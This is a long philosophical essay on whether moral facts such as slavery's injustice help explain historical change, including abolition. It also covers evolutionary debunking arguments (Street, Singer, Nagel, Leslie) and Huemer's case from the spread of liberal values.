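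Cohen then argues that slavery's conflict with slaves' interests also made it less viable. Slaves ran away, broke tools, worked slowly and sometimes rebelled, and owners had to pay for overseers and patrols. A slave society was also vulnerable in war, because its enemies could recruit its slaves. In the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black men, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army. The Confederacy agreed to enlist slaves only in March 1865, weeks before it collapsed. Slavery also provoked moral opposition among people who were not slaves. Cohen concludes that slavery's injustice helped to end it, because the damage to slaves' interests both made it unjust and weakened it.

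But anyone could accept Cohen's history and leave out the word "unjust". Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, argues that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world. We can say that slavery hurt slaves, that they resisted, and that other people came to believe it was wrong. Adding that it really was wrong seems to explain nothing further. *Just No Damned Good* makes much the same objection. Its title comes from Sturgeon's claim that Midshipman Woodworth failed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada, because he was no damned good. The facts that made Woodworth no good would explain his failure equally well.

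A common reply is that a general explanation can tell us more than a detailed one. When a glass cracks because the water in it is at 100°C, particular molecules crack it, but others would have done so if those had moved differently. Only the explanation that cites the temperature tells us this. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, uses an argument by David Brink to apply the idea to South Africa under apartheid. Slightly different racial laws would also have provoked protest, so the injustice common to all these systems explains the protests better than the particular laws in force.

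This shows that we need a general description, but it may not have to be a moral one. Sinclair notes that he replaced "racial oppression" in Brink's original example with "injustice" to fit his discussion. Both terms express moral criticism, but the description "laws that severely harm most of the population for the benefit of a minority" is about as general and expresses much less of it.

Cohen has a better answer, which is that to call slavery unjust is to say more than that people's interests conflicted. Laws against burglary conflict with the interests of burglars, who also resist, but householders don't form a mass movement to support them. Slaves' interests were legitimate, meaning that people who wanted fair terms for everyone would have to respect them. If outsiders can recognize this, we should expect slaves, but not burglars, to find allies who have nothing to gain.

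Leiter can reply that the allies needed only to believe that the slaves' claims were legitimate. That's true, but we still need to explain why they believed it. If people form such beliefs because of fashion or propaganda, whatever the facts are, then slavery's injustice plays no part in the explanation. But if people with no stake in slavery tend to form them when they learn what it does to slaves, they are responding to the features that make it unjust. I think this is the strongest version of Cohen's case, though it makes his conclusion depend on who turned against slavery and what persuaded them.

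Sinclair accepts that some moral explanations are good but denies that they establish realism. Someone who thinks "unjust" expresses disapproval can still use the word to pick out arrangements that oppress people, and can predict that such arrangements will cause revolts. Michael Huemer defends a realist alternative, on which moral truth helps explain abolition without causing anything.

Blake (2012), reviewing Cohen's collected essays, doubts that knowing an institution is unjust helps much in predicting whether it will survive, because its defenders can always persuade themselves that it is just. He thinks many Americans do this about economic inequality. He also questions whether slavery in the United States ended as completely as its legal abolition suggests. After federal troops left the South in 1877, white Southerners brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant,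 under the system of segregation known as Jim Crow. Congress did not outlaw most of Jim Crow until 1964 and 1965, a century after emancipation.

### Revolts, petitions and profits

Slaves resisted wherever there was slavery, so resistance alone can't explain why slavery ended when it did. Spartacus and his followers fought Rome from 73 to 71 BC. The Romans crucified some 6,000 of them, and slavery continued for centuries.

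The revolt in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, was far more successful. It began in August 1791, when the colony had close to half a million slaves. In February 1794, with the rebels in arms and Britain and Spain invading, the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. His army failed to hold Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804, but it held Guadeloupe, where slavery lasted until 1848. The French had heard the same arguments about both colonies, and the outcomes differed largely for military reasons.

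Tam writes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that until the 1770s only a tiny part of the British elite and clergy opposed slavery, and most people saw the slave trade as a necessary evil. The organized campaign in Britain began in 1787. Campaigners published testimony about the Atlantic crossing, held public meetings and encouraged people to give up slave-grown sugar. In 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 names. Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, when the House of Commons approved the bill by 283 votes to 16.

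If people joined the campaign because slavery was wrong, they should have joined even where they stood to lose money. Some did in Manchester, where more than 10,000 people signed a petition in 1788 although the town sold goods to slave traders and used slave-grown cotton. But most Britons risked little more than higher sugar prices, and Liverpool, the main slaving port, defended the trade.

The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the British Caribbean had been in decline since the American Revolution and that industrial Britain no longer needed it. Seymour Drescher challenged this in *Econocide* (1977), finding that the islands' trade was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade and was at least as important to Britain as it had been a generation earlier. His title refers to his view that Britain had killed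 a profitable business.

Slavery was also profitable in the American South. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that farms with slaves there produced about 35 percent more than free Northern farms from the same land, labor and capital. Critics disputed the figure and the methods behind it, but few economic historians now think that Southern slavery was about to collapse because it was unprofitable. Resistance certainly cost planters money, but they apparently still made a profit, which weakens Cohen's claim that resistance made slavery less viable.

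Self-interest did help the campaign in smaller ways. In 1806, during the war with Napoleon, abolitionists won a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented the law as a way to hurt the enemy. Industry may also have helped by making Britain rich enough to afford abolition and by producing townspeople who read newspapers and signed petitions. But these claims are much weaker than Williams's claim that abolition paid.

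Britain then spent heavily to stop other countries' slave traders. Between 1808 and the 1860s its navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, though traders still carried away some three million Africans in those decades. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the whole effort against the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Spending on that scale is hard to explain as disguised greed. Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of the effort to British party politics, because governments needed the votes of religious opponents of slavery.

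Britain's campaign abroad often relied on force. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and attacked slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban on importing slaves that year, and within about two years imports fell from tens of thousands of people a year to almost none. Brazil had its own opponents of slavery, but the timing of the ban owed a great deal to British force. A norm backed by the strongest navy can spread this way whether or not it is true.

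### Anderson on argument and resistance

In essays and lectures published between 2014 and 2016, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that moral argument did little by itself to end slavery because power distorts people's reasoning. As Tam quotes her, "Power makes people morally blind." In her view, people who can impose their wishes on others easily confuse what they want with what is right.

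Anderson finds this bias even among slavery's opponents. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet held that slavery violated universal rights, but he wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. After emancipation, many white abolitionists saw that former slaves refused to work long hours and grew less food for sale, and concluded that they were unfit for freedom. Anderson thinks the freed people were feeding their families first and avoiding work for a boss, as free farmers usually do.

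Anderson believes that contention, by which she means protest, disobedience, flight and rebellion, corrects this bias where argument alone fails. It forces powerful people to listen, because they can no longer routinely get their way. It also gives them evidence, as when men who fought in wars for their freedom made it harder to claim that Black people were incapable of being free. In the French Caribbean, unrest exposed the worst abuses, and the authorities responded by granting slaves Saturday afternoons off and the right to make formal complaints against their masters.

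Anderson adds to Railton's account that slave unrest could help people judge more accurately, by correcting false beliefs about the slaves. If unrest only raised the cost of slavery, its effect would show how much power the slaves had. But contention can also reverse moral progress. White Southerners used marches, boycotts and murder to overturn Black people's political rights in the 1870s, and many Northerners concluded that Reconstruction, the federal effort to protect those rights, was not worth the trouble. So we have to look at what people learned from a struggle as well as who won it.

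Tam objects that the British campaign doesn't fit Anderson's account. Most of the people who signed petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons, and slaves in the colonies had no direct part in the campaign. Tam also doesn't think Britons had to discover that slavery was wrong, since arguably most already knew. They went along with it because it was an accepted part of British life, and abolitionists changed this by persuading them that the trade disgraced the nation. On this view, people responded to national honor more than to a new moral insight.

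Tam's objection is stronger for 1807 than for 1833, though even the early campaign included former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, who toured Britain to promote his widely sold 1789 autobiography. In December 1831 as many as 60,000 slaves in Jamaica joined a strike that became a revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. Missionaries whose chapels the planters' supporters had burned returned to Britain and described what they had seen, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. Petitioners and rebels both contributed, and it's difficult to say how long either would have taken to end slavery without the other.

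### Was abolition likely?

Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) starts from the same observation as Tam, that people had disliked slavery long before anyone organized against it. Brown, a historian, argues that the American Revolution did much to turn that dislike into a campaign. During the dispute, British and American writers accused one another of hypocrisy about slavery. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to restore the nation's moral reputation. American independence also took the mainland slaveholders out of the empire, so they could not join the Caribbean planters in blocking abolition. If Britain had settled its quarrel with the colonies in the 1770s, the campaign might have come much later or failed.

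In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill relies on Brown's work to argue that abolition may have been highly contingent, meaning it could easily have gone otherwise. He finds it plausible that slavery could still be widespread in a world with modern technology. Slavery had existed in most large societies without any lasting mass movement against it, and an industrial economy can use forced labor. Earlier bans had failed. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang, for example, forbade the sale of slaves in AD 9 but gave up the ban about three years later.

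However, opposition to slavery appeared in several places within a few decades, which makes it less likely to have been an accident of any one place. Quakers in Philadelphia barred their members from owning slaves in 1776, Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. But these cases were not independent, because Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote to one another and reformers read the same books. Many later abolitions happened under British or other foreign pressure. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981.

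Whether abolition would have happened at all is a separate question from when it happened. Suppose that under eighteenth-century British conditions a successful movement had a 1 percent chance of starting in any given year. Its start in 1787 would then be an accident, but the chance of one starting within 200 years would be 87 percent. If the yearly chance was only 0.1 percent, the chance within 200 years would be 18 percent. Nobody knows the real yearly chance. It must have been much lower in earlier times, since at 1 percent a year such a movement would almost certainly have started at some point in the previous two thousand years. Something had therefore changed by the eighteenth century. More people could read and organize, which should help them recognize an injustice but would also help them spread any other opinion.

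Drescher agrees that slavery was not dying by itself. In *Abolition* (2009) he argues that it was still expanding when its opponents organized, and he gives most of the credit for ending it to the popular movement against it. He also covers the twentieth century, when forced labor returned to Europe on a huge scale in the Soviet camps and under the Nazis. In 1944 Germany, a country with high literacy and a long tradition of moral philosophy, had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them there by compulsion. The Nazi forced labor system ended when the Allied armies defeated Germany in 1945.

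## Can evolved minds know moral truth? From Singer to Street and Nagel

Cohen's explanation of abolition depends on people being able to recognize an injustice that doesn't harm them. This ability is hard to explain by natural selection alone, as is the sympathy for all nations that Darwin described. Peter Singer thinks people reasoned their way beyond what selection favored. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that this appeal to reasoning can't save moral realism, because reasoning has to start from values that selection shaped.

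### Singer's escalator

*The Expanding Circle* (Singer 1981) begins with tendencies that early humans shared with other social animals. Selection can explain why they helped their relatives, returned favors and, more weakly, stood by their group. But while a dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself, a person who takes other people's nuts and guards her own has to justify what she does. If she says that the arrangement benefits her, nobody else has any reason to accept it. She needs a reason that applies to everyone, such as the principle that the best fighters deserve the most nuts. She may have chosen this principle because she fights well, but it gives other good fighters the same claim, and it will count against her when she gets old.

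Singer compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Thomas Hobbes once came across a theorem in an open copy of Euclid and swore it was impossible, but he followed the proof back through earlier theorems until he had to accept it. Similarly, people who learned to count for practical purposes had no idea that counting would lead to square roots and calculus.

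In ethics, the escalator starts when people accept that their own interests don't count for more than those of others in their group just because they are their own. They can then ask why their group's interests should count for more than another group's. They can't answer "because it is our group", since they have already rejected that kind of answer. Singer thinks the same question later arises about other species, and that the process can properly stop only when moral concern includes every being that can feel.

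One of Singer's historical examples is the law of inheritance. In many parts of Europe, the authorities used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code then limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave similar rights, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer takes this as a case of reasoning leading people beyond reciprocity. But France also stood to gain by attracting wealthy foreigners, so the law might have changed without anyone's reasoning about brotherhood.

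The escalator argument also depends on more than consistency. Someone can consistently hold that every nation should put its own people first, since this rule treats all nations alike. She would be inconsistent only if she claimed a privilege for her nation that she denied to others. To reach equal concern for everyone, she also has to accept that one person's interests matter as much as another's, which doesn't follow from logic alone.

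In 1981, Singer doubted that there were moral truths independent of living beings and hoped to do without them. In an afterword to the 2011 edition, he conceded that "my interests are no more important than yours" is already a moral claim, so he couldn't call it true while denying that moral claims can be true. By then, the philosopher Derek Parfit had made him more open to objective moral truths.

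Whether people will act on such reasoning is another question. Singer points out that many people who could easily raise ten children use contraception, so reason can override what selection would favor. He admits that this example is limited, because contraception lets people satisfy an evolved desire for sex, whereas equal concern for strangers competes directly with an evolved love of family. Blood donors are a better example. More than a million people a year gave blood in Britain, unpaid and without learning who received it. When the researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given, fewer than 2 percent mentioned anything like self-interest. So people do help strangers who can't repay them, but the donors' answers don't show that reasoning led them to do it. Like Darwin, Edward Westermarck, writing early in the twentieth century, thought that sympathy widened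 as communities grew. Singer accepts that this happened too.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against the stronger form of realism, which holds that truths about value don't depend on our attitudes, even those we would have after reflection. Her first premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. She thinks people's moral judgments are influenced by simpler tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to their child demands a response, and that people inherit these tendencies rather than the judgments themselves.

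Street's evidence is that people almost everywhere think they should protect their own lives, return favors and do more for their own children than for strangers. The opposite judgments are just as conceivable, but hardly anyone holds them. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help their offspring and return favors. Street expects that if we had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by others, our considered opinions about infanticide would also differ.

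She then asks realists how this influence is related to moral truth. They might say it isn't related. In that case, forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Realists would have to believe either that selection led us to moral truth by an astonishing coincidence or that most of our values are probably mistaken.

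Realists might say instead that selection favored ancestors who could see moral truths. Parfit suggested something like this when he wrote that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She calls its main rival the adaptive link account. On that account, certain judgments spread because they led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them reproduce, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

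Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to feed and protect them, so more of their children survived. According to the tracking account, these parents were seeing a moral truth, and seeing it helped them reproduce. But the judgment would have had the same effect on their children's survival whether or not it was true. Believing that a lion is coming, by contrast, helps only if a lion is coming. Street applies Harman's question about the burning cat to the origin of our values and answers it as he did.

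| Judgment | Explanation if selection favored seeing moral truth | Explanation if selection favored useful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Parents should care for their own children | It is true, and our ancestors saw that it is | Parents who cared for their children left more of them |
| Outsiders deserve worse treatment than one's own group | None, if the judgment is false | Help went to relatives and to people likely to return it |
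| Purple things are a reason to scream (nobody thinks so) | It is false | Screaming at them would do no good |

Street concludes that the adaptive link account is simpler, because it doesn't need independent moral truths, and clearer, because it describes how each judgment helped our ancestors. It also explains mistakes such as prejudice against outsiders, which is very common. A theory on which we evolved to see moral truth has trouble explaining why we make that mistake so easily.

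Street avoids the dilemma by holding that what is valuable depends on people's values, which came from selection and many other causes. On one view of this kind, a moral judgment is true for a person if it would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. People can still make mistakes, since a prejudice may not survive that scrutiny. But a society of lion-like people whose approval of infanticide did survive it would not be mistaken. Moral progress would then mean improvement by the standards of the people judging it, and such judgments would always face the hindsight problem.

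Street says the argument works for any cause, genetic or not, that has shaped our values extensively and whose influence science could explain without mentioning moral truth. Culture is an obvious candidate.

### Does a further fact explain the match?

Naturalist realists can reply that some moral facts are easy to see. If the duty to care for children consists in facts about what children need, then ancestors who noticed that a child was hungry were noticing something morally important, and noticing it clearly helped them reproduce. Street answers that we still have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, and we do this by relying on moral judgments that selection also shaped. Lion-like philosophers using the same method might identify duty with different facts. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account more directly and argues that the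 three main objections to it fail.

In 2010 David Enoch offered another reply, which doesn't require selection to have tracked moral truth. He suggested that survival is usually good. If so, selection gave creatures roughly true beliefs about what is good by favoring those that valued whatever helped them survive, even though the truth of those beliefs did nothing to spread them. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a further fact, that survival is usually good, connects the beliefs with the truth.

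Suppose selection settled people's answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions without regard to truth, and each answer had an independent, even chance of being right. The chance of getting all ten right would be 1 in 1,024. But if all ten answers follow from the assumption that survival is good, only that assumption needs to be true for all ten to be right. Creatures could have come to value many other things, though, and the example doesn't show how likely it is that survival is the right thing to value.

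Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Darwin's theory gives realists nothing new to worry about. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then selection pushed our beliefs in roughly the right direction, because it led us to value pleasure and avoid pain. If that assumption is false, then we are badly wrong about value, and realists should accept that.

In later papers, Street objects that explanations like these assume what they should prove. The question is whether evolved creatures have any reason to trust their values, and Enoch begins by trusting one of them. Realists can answer that we can't check our eyesight without using our senses either. Street thinks the cases differ because biologists can describe how seeing a cliff keeps an animal from falling off it. Their explanation could have failed, and it does more than repeat that what we see is there.

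Darwin's hive-bee people, who think it their duty to kill their brothers, could also use Enoch's method. They could start from the claim that only the hive's success is good, add that selection favored creatures who served the hive, and conclude that their values are true. A realist can reply that their premise is false and ours is true. This position is consistent, and it shows that moral knowledge is possible even if selection didn't track moral truth. But it gives someone who isn't already confident of our values no new reason to think that our premise is the true one.

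Pain is perhaps the best place for realists to start, but Street argues that even pain's badness depends on our attitudes. If "pain" just names a certain sensation, a person could take a drug that made it enjoyable, and it isn't clear why it would still be bad for her. If a sensation has to be unwelcome to count as pain, then part of what makes it bad is that she dislikes it. Many realists can accept the second definition. They deny that believing pain is bad makes it bad, but they can still agree that an unpleasant feeling involves dislike.

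Even so, this is only a small part of morality. Street limits her discussion to whether a person's pain gives that person a reason to avoid it. Slaveholders knew that whipping hurt, which is why they used it, but they failed to see, or didn't care, that other people's pain gave them a reason to stop.

### Can reasoning correct what evolution got wrong?

Realists can say that reason lets us correct for selection's influence on our values, as a compass lets a sailor correct for wind and tides. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she says that it uses some values to test others. If selection distorted all of them, we are using distorted values to test other distorted values.

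Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek replied in 2012 that evolution may have distorted some moral beliefs much less than others. Their main example comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that each of us should regard any other person's good as much as our own, unless it is a smaller good or we are less sure of achieving it. Selection would hardly favor this principle, because parents who followed it would sometimes neglect their own children to help strangers. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude that we probably know it by reason. On their view, evolution undermines the belief that we owe more to our own children simply because they are ours, but it does not undermine impartial concern.

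In his 2011 afterword, Singer discusses a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it would kill one person, but they wouldn't push a stranger in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that thinking about cases like the push increased activity in brain areas associated with emotion. The few who approved of pushing showed more activity in areas associated with reasoning. Singer suggests that most of us have an old revulsion against close-up violence, which our ancestors needed, but no such feeling about railroad switches. That may explain why people judge the two cases differently, but he admits that brain scans can't show which judgment is right. Careful thinking can also lead to a false conclusion.

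Relying on Sidgwick's principle raises two further difficulties. First, even if genes don't explain why people accept it, culture might. The idea that everyone matters equally is useful to a religion that seeks converts everywhere and to an empire with many peoples. Second, as Guy Kahane has pointed out, the principle requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. If the answer is pleasure and the absence of pain, evolution explains that belief very well. Anyone who distrusts every belief that evolution explains will have to distrust this one too, and will then have no account of what is good to use with the principle.

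Some realists answer that Street's argument would also make us doubt arithmetic. Singer repeats a story about baboons that stay away from a thicket if four hunters go in and only three come out. A baboon that got the subtraction wrong might walk into the fourth hunter. At first, then, arithmetic seems safe from Street's argument. The correct count is useful because a hunter really is left, whereas caring for children is useful whether or not we have a duty to do it.

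The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argued in 2012 that realists about numbers seem to be in the same position as realists about duties, since numbers don't cause anything either. We can explain why the baboon's caution is useful by pointing to the remaining hunter, without supposing that numbers exist. If we can know about numbers anyway, the fact that duties cause nothing doesn't rule out knowing about them. But this doesn't resolve the problem of the hive-bees, because it is easy to describe creatures that thrive with values opposed to ours and much harder to describe creatures that thrive while miscounting hunters.

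*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents a similar reply about reasons for belief. If selection undermines objective reasons for action, it should also undermine objective reasons to believe anything, including the theory of evolution. Parfit thought that when we know an argument is valid and has true premises, we have a decisive reason to accept its conclusion, and that this is a normative truth. Street suspects that her argument does extend to reasons for belief, and she is willing to accept that. She can still give arguments, since she denies only that reasons are independent of our attitudes. But many people who would accept her view about ethics would not accept it about reasons for belief.

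None of these replies uses evidence from history. Huemer later offered one that does, based on the direction in which values have changed.

### Nagel: keeping realism and changing the science

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts Street's claim that moral realism conflicts with the Darwinian account of our values. Street concludes that realism is false, but Nagel concludes that the Darwinian account leaves something out, because he is more confident that pain is really bad than that current biology is complete. He makes similar arguments about consciousness and reason.

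Nagel rejects chance, a creator and undirected physical laws as explanations of how such minds arose, according to Law & Liberty. He prefers what he calls natural teleology. The Mises Institute's *Moral Realism vs. Evolutionary Biology* quotes his suggestion that nature might have "a propensity to give rise to beings of the kind that have a good". He supposes that the laws of physics leave more than one next step open, and that further laws make the steps toward life and mind more likely than physics alone would. In *Explaining Value*, Lott (2014) describes this view as treating value as the goal that explains why living things emerged and evolved.

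If Nagel is right, it is no coincidence that we can recognize what is good, because nature tends to produce creatures who can. This would be a tracking account that relies on new laws of nature. Value would also help explain what exists, as the strongest version of the belief that valuable things last requires.

A review of *Mind and Cosmos* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that one can equally well argue from the truth of evolution to the falsity of moral realism, as Street does. The choice depends on which belief one would rather give up. But Street and Nagel both assume that the two beliefs conflict. If Enoch or Skarsaune is right that evolved creatures could have true moral beliefs without tracking moral truth, Nagel doesn't need to revise evolutionary theory.

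The scientific part of Nagel's proposal is also thin. Inference complains that Nagel, who admits he is a layman in science, doesn't give his reasons in any detail. He doesn't say how strong the propensity is or where biologists should look for it. Life has existed on Earth for about three and a half billion years, and most organisms are still single-celled. He could reply that nature only has to produce some creatures with minds, but a tendency that weak would be very hard to distinguish from luck.

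Even if nature has this tendency, it may not favor good outcomes. Nagel describes beings for whom things can be good or bad, and these include slaves. A universe that tends to produce such beings will contain suffering as well as happiness. His theory offers some hope of moral progress, since creatures who can recognize what is good may act on it. But it gives no reason to think a just society will outlast an unjust one that is better armed.

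### Leslie: existing because it is good

The philosopher John Leslie had proposed a larger role for value in his 1970 paper "The theory that the world exists because it should", where he used it to try to explain why anything exists at all. Leslie thinks that even if nothing existed, not even God, it would still be true that a good world ought to exist, because the absence of everything would be unfortunate even with nobody there to regret it. This requirement wouldn't depend on any existing thing, so it could explain why things exist without a creator. In Closer To Truth's *An Interview with John Leslie*, he asks whether the need for a good world could "be itself creatively effective".

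This is a very strong form of realism, because Leslie's view depends on there having been ethical requirements before anything existed. Street writes that nothing was valuable before life began, because value came into the world with creatures that valued things.

Philosophers call the theory extreme axiarchism, meaning rule by value. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, thought it would be very strange for ethical requirements to create things, but logically possible. Leslie (2000), in *Our place in the cosmos*, uses this point to defend the theory. If an ethical requirement could create something without contradiction, then logic doesn't explain why such requirements are powerless, so anyone who says they must be powerless also relies on an unexplained necessity. This puts the two sides in a more similar position, but it doesn't provide any evidence that ethical requirements have ever created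 anything.

The existence of evil is strong evidence against axiarchism. Puccetti (1993), in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to*, objects that the universe could certainly be better than it is. Philosophy Now's *The Best Possible World But Not For Us* gives the example of an evolutionary process that caused less pain. Nagasawa, in *Personal Theism vs. A-personal Axiarchism*, argues that axiarchism shares this problem with belief in a good God, even though it leaves out a person to blame. If a world exists because it is good, we should expect a better one than this, whether or not anybody chose it.

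Leslie's later view gives him a partial answer. He suggests that nothing exists except divine thinking, and that our universe is one of the things worth thinking about. It wouldn't have to be the best possible universe, only good enough to be worth including. But then the theory fits nearly any universe that contains more good than bad, so our observations can do little to support or refute it.

There is also no known way for a requirement to bring about what it requires. Hungry people ought to have food, but that alone never feeds them. Leslie's defenders could reply that a world with regular laws is better than one where bread appears whenever someone needs it. But then ordinary causes determine everything that happens within the world, including who is enslaved and for how long.

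## The worldwide spread of liberal values as evidence for moral truth

Most replies to Street try to show that evolved creatures could know moral truths, but the philosopher Michael Huemer argues from history that they do. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he points out that people in nearly every country have become far more liberal over the past few centuries. He defines liberal values as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence, so most conservatives today are liberals in his sense. He thinks the best explanation of the change is that liberal values are correct.

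Huemer's argument requires only that some people can sometimes recognize a moral truth by reason, much as they recognize mathematical truths, and that these small successes add up over many generations. He accepts that genes and culture explain much of what people believe about ethics, and that only a small minority of moral beliefs may amount to knowledge.

### The record Huemer wants to explain

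Huemer begins with violence. He cites figures for seven small-scale societies that anthropologists have studied and for human remains from sixteen archaeological sites. He reports estimates that in such societies other people cause 10 to 30 percent of all deaths, mostly in war. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. Attitudes to violence changed too. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting US vice president, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable now.

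Medieval authorities executed people for offenses such as gossip and stealing cabbages. They tortured suspected witches until the suspects named others, whom the authorities could then torture. Over the past four hundred years, governments in Europe and most of the world have abolished torture as a method of investigation. Huemer also lists when 49 countries abolished slavery, mostly in the last two centuries, and when countries let women vote, mostly after about 1920. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half were by 2010.

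His last example is the end of the British and French empires. He thinks Britain gave up India because the British had a conscience, whereas Genghis Khan would have executed someone like Gandhi. This is probably too generous, since Britain was deep in debt after the Second World War and could hardly afford to hold India by force.

Huemer argues that values have not changed in a random walk, where each step is as likely to go one way as the other. His three reasons are that the changes all fit one moral outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. He says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

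The fit between the issues suggests a common cause, but it also means that the trends are not independent evidence. If one attitude, such as respect for strangers, caused all of them, there may be only one trend to explain. The abolitions of slavery in different countries weren't independent of one another either.

### Could selection explain it?

Huemer presents evolutionary debunkers such as Street with a trilemma. If liberal values have always helped people reproduce, selection had some 200,000 years before recorded history to spread them, and it is a mystery why they became common only recently. If liberal values don't help people reproduce, selection may explain why most people in history were illiberal, but it can't explain why so many are liberal now. Huemer welcomes the second option because it discredits only illiberal values, which he rejects.

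Liberal values might still have begun to help people reproduce, but only in modern societies. Huemer replies that values have changed much too fast for natural selection to explain. No gene for racism vanished from the American population in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think racists started having fewer children than everyone else.

A rough calculation supports him. In Gallup's polls, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. If children always inherited their parents' opinion and nobody changed their mind, the people who approved would have needed about ten times as many surviving children as those who disapproved, for two and a half generations in a row.

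Genes can also have different effects in different conditions, so perhaps people have always had a tendency to become liberal when they are safe and well fed. Huemer objects that aristocrats were safe and well fed, yet they oppressed everybody else. The economist Robin Hanson answers in *Testing Moral Progress* that many differences between rich and poor countries don't appear between rich and poor people within a country. For example, rich countries have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even where rich people have about as many children as their poorer neighbors. So living in a rich society could make people liberal even if being rich in a poor society did not. Hanson adds that this response to wealth need not be useful today, so Huemer can't rule it out by asking what advantage it brings.

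The trilemma is about genes, but culture can change much faster than genes do. Huemer agrees that most of us think slavery is wrong because we were taught so, but he says this only raises the question of why so many cultures started teaching it. He also rejects explaining each change separately. If slavery declined because it suited farming better than industry, it would be a coincidence that women got the vote and war lost its glamour at about the same time. A single cause behind all the changes would avoid the coincidence. Huemer leaves it to antirealists to find one, and Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster have since proposed explanations that don't involve moral truth.

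### From Locke's toleration to a law of progress

Huemer's own explanation starts with a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbors. They pick up their society's errors like everyone else, but they notice one or two of them. They seldom see the whole truth, because it is hard to believe something very far from what everyone around you believes. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 that governments should tolerate other religions, but he made an exception for atheists because he thought that promises and oaths meant nothing to people who denied God. Once Locke's readers had accepted toleration for believers, it was a much smaller step for later reformers to include atheists.

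Huemer thinks reformers tend to win for two reasons. Noticing a common error takes some independence of mind, so reformers are on average more rational than their opponents and come across better in debate. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. A talented writer who wants more tolerance for homosexuality will have more influence than a steelworker who doesn't.

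But educated people can share an error too. In the early twentieth century, many scientists, professors and progressive politicians supported eugenics, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Huemer can say that later reformers corrected this mistake. Still, the process he describes would look much the same if influential people were merely spreading preferences they happened to share, because each generation would move a little further in the direction it liked and think the previous one had seen only part of the moral truth.

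The process also has trouble explaining the timing. If reformers in each generation closed a tenth of the remaining gap between their society's values and the truth, the biggest changes would come at the start, and only 12 percent of the gap would remain after twenty generations, or about five hundred years. Huemer says, however, that the trend has gone on for millennia and has accelerated in the last two hundred years. Hanson argues that if people were learning moral truths, values should change fastest when people are getting the most relevant experience or doing the most thinking, so Huemer needs a reason to believe there has recently been much more of either. Printing, mass schooling and cheap travel are a plausible reason, though they would help any other idea spread as well.

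If this process works, Huemer argues, slavery's injustice helps explain its abolition in five steps:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

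Railton and Cohen tried to show how injustice produces effects, but Huemer thinks moral facts cause nothing. He relies instead on the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that we explain an event by showing how it could be inferred from general regularities and the circumstances. Like other realists, he appeals to arithmetic to show that we can know about things that cause nothing.

A well-known difficulty for Hempel's view is that we can often predict things from facts that don't explain them. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, for example, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Huemer answers in a note that the injustice of slavery comes before abolition in the order of explanation, which isn't true of the barometer and the storm. His answer seems right if people can recognize injustice.

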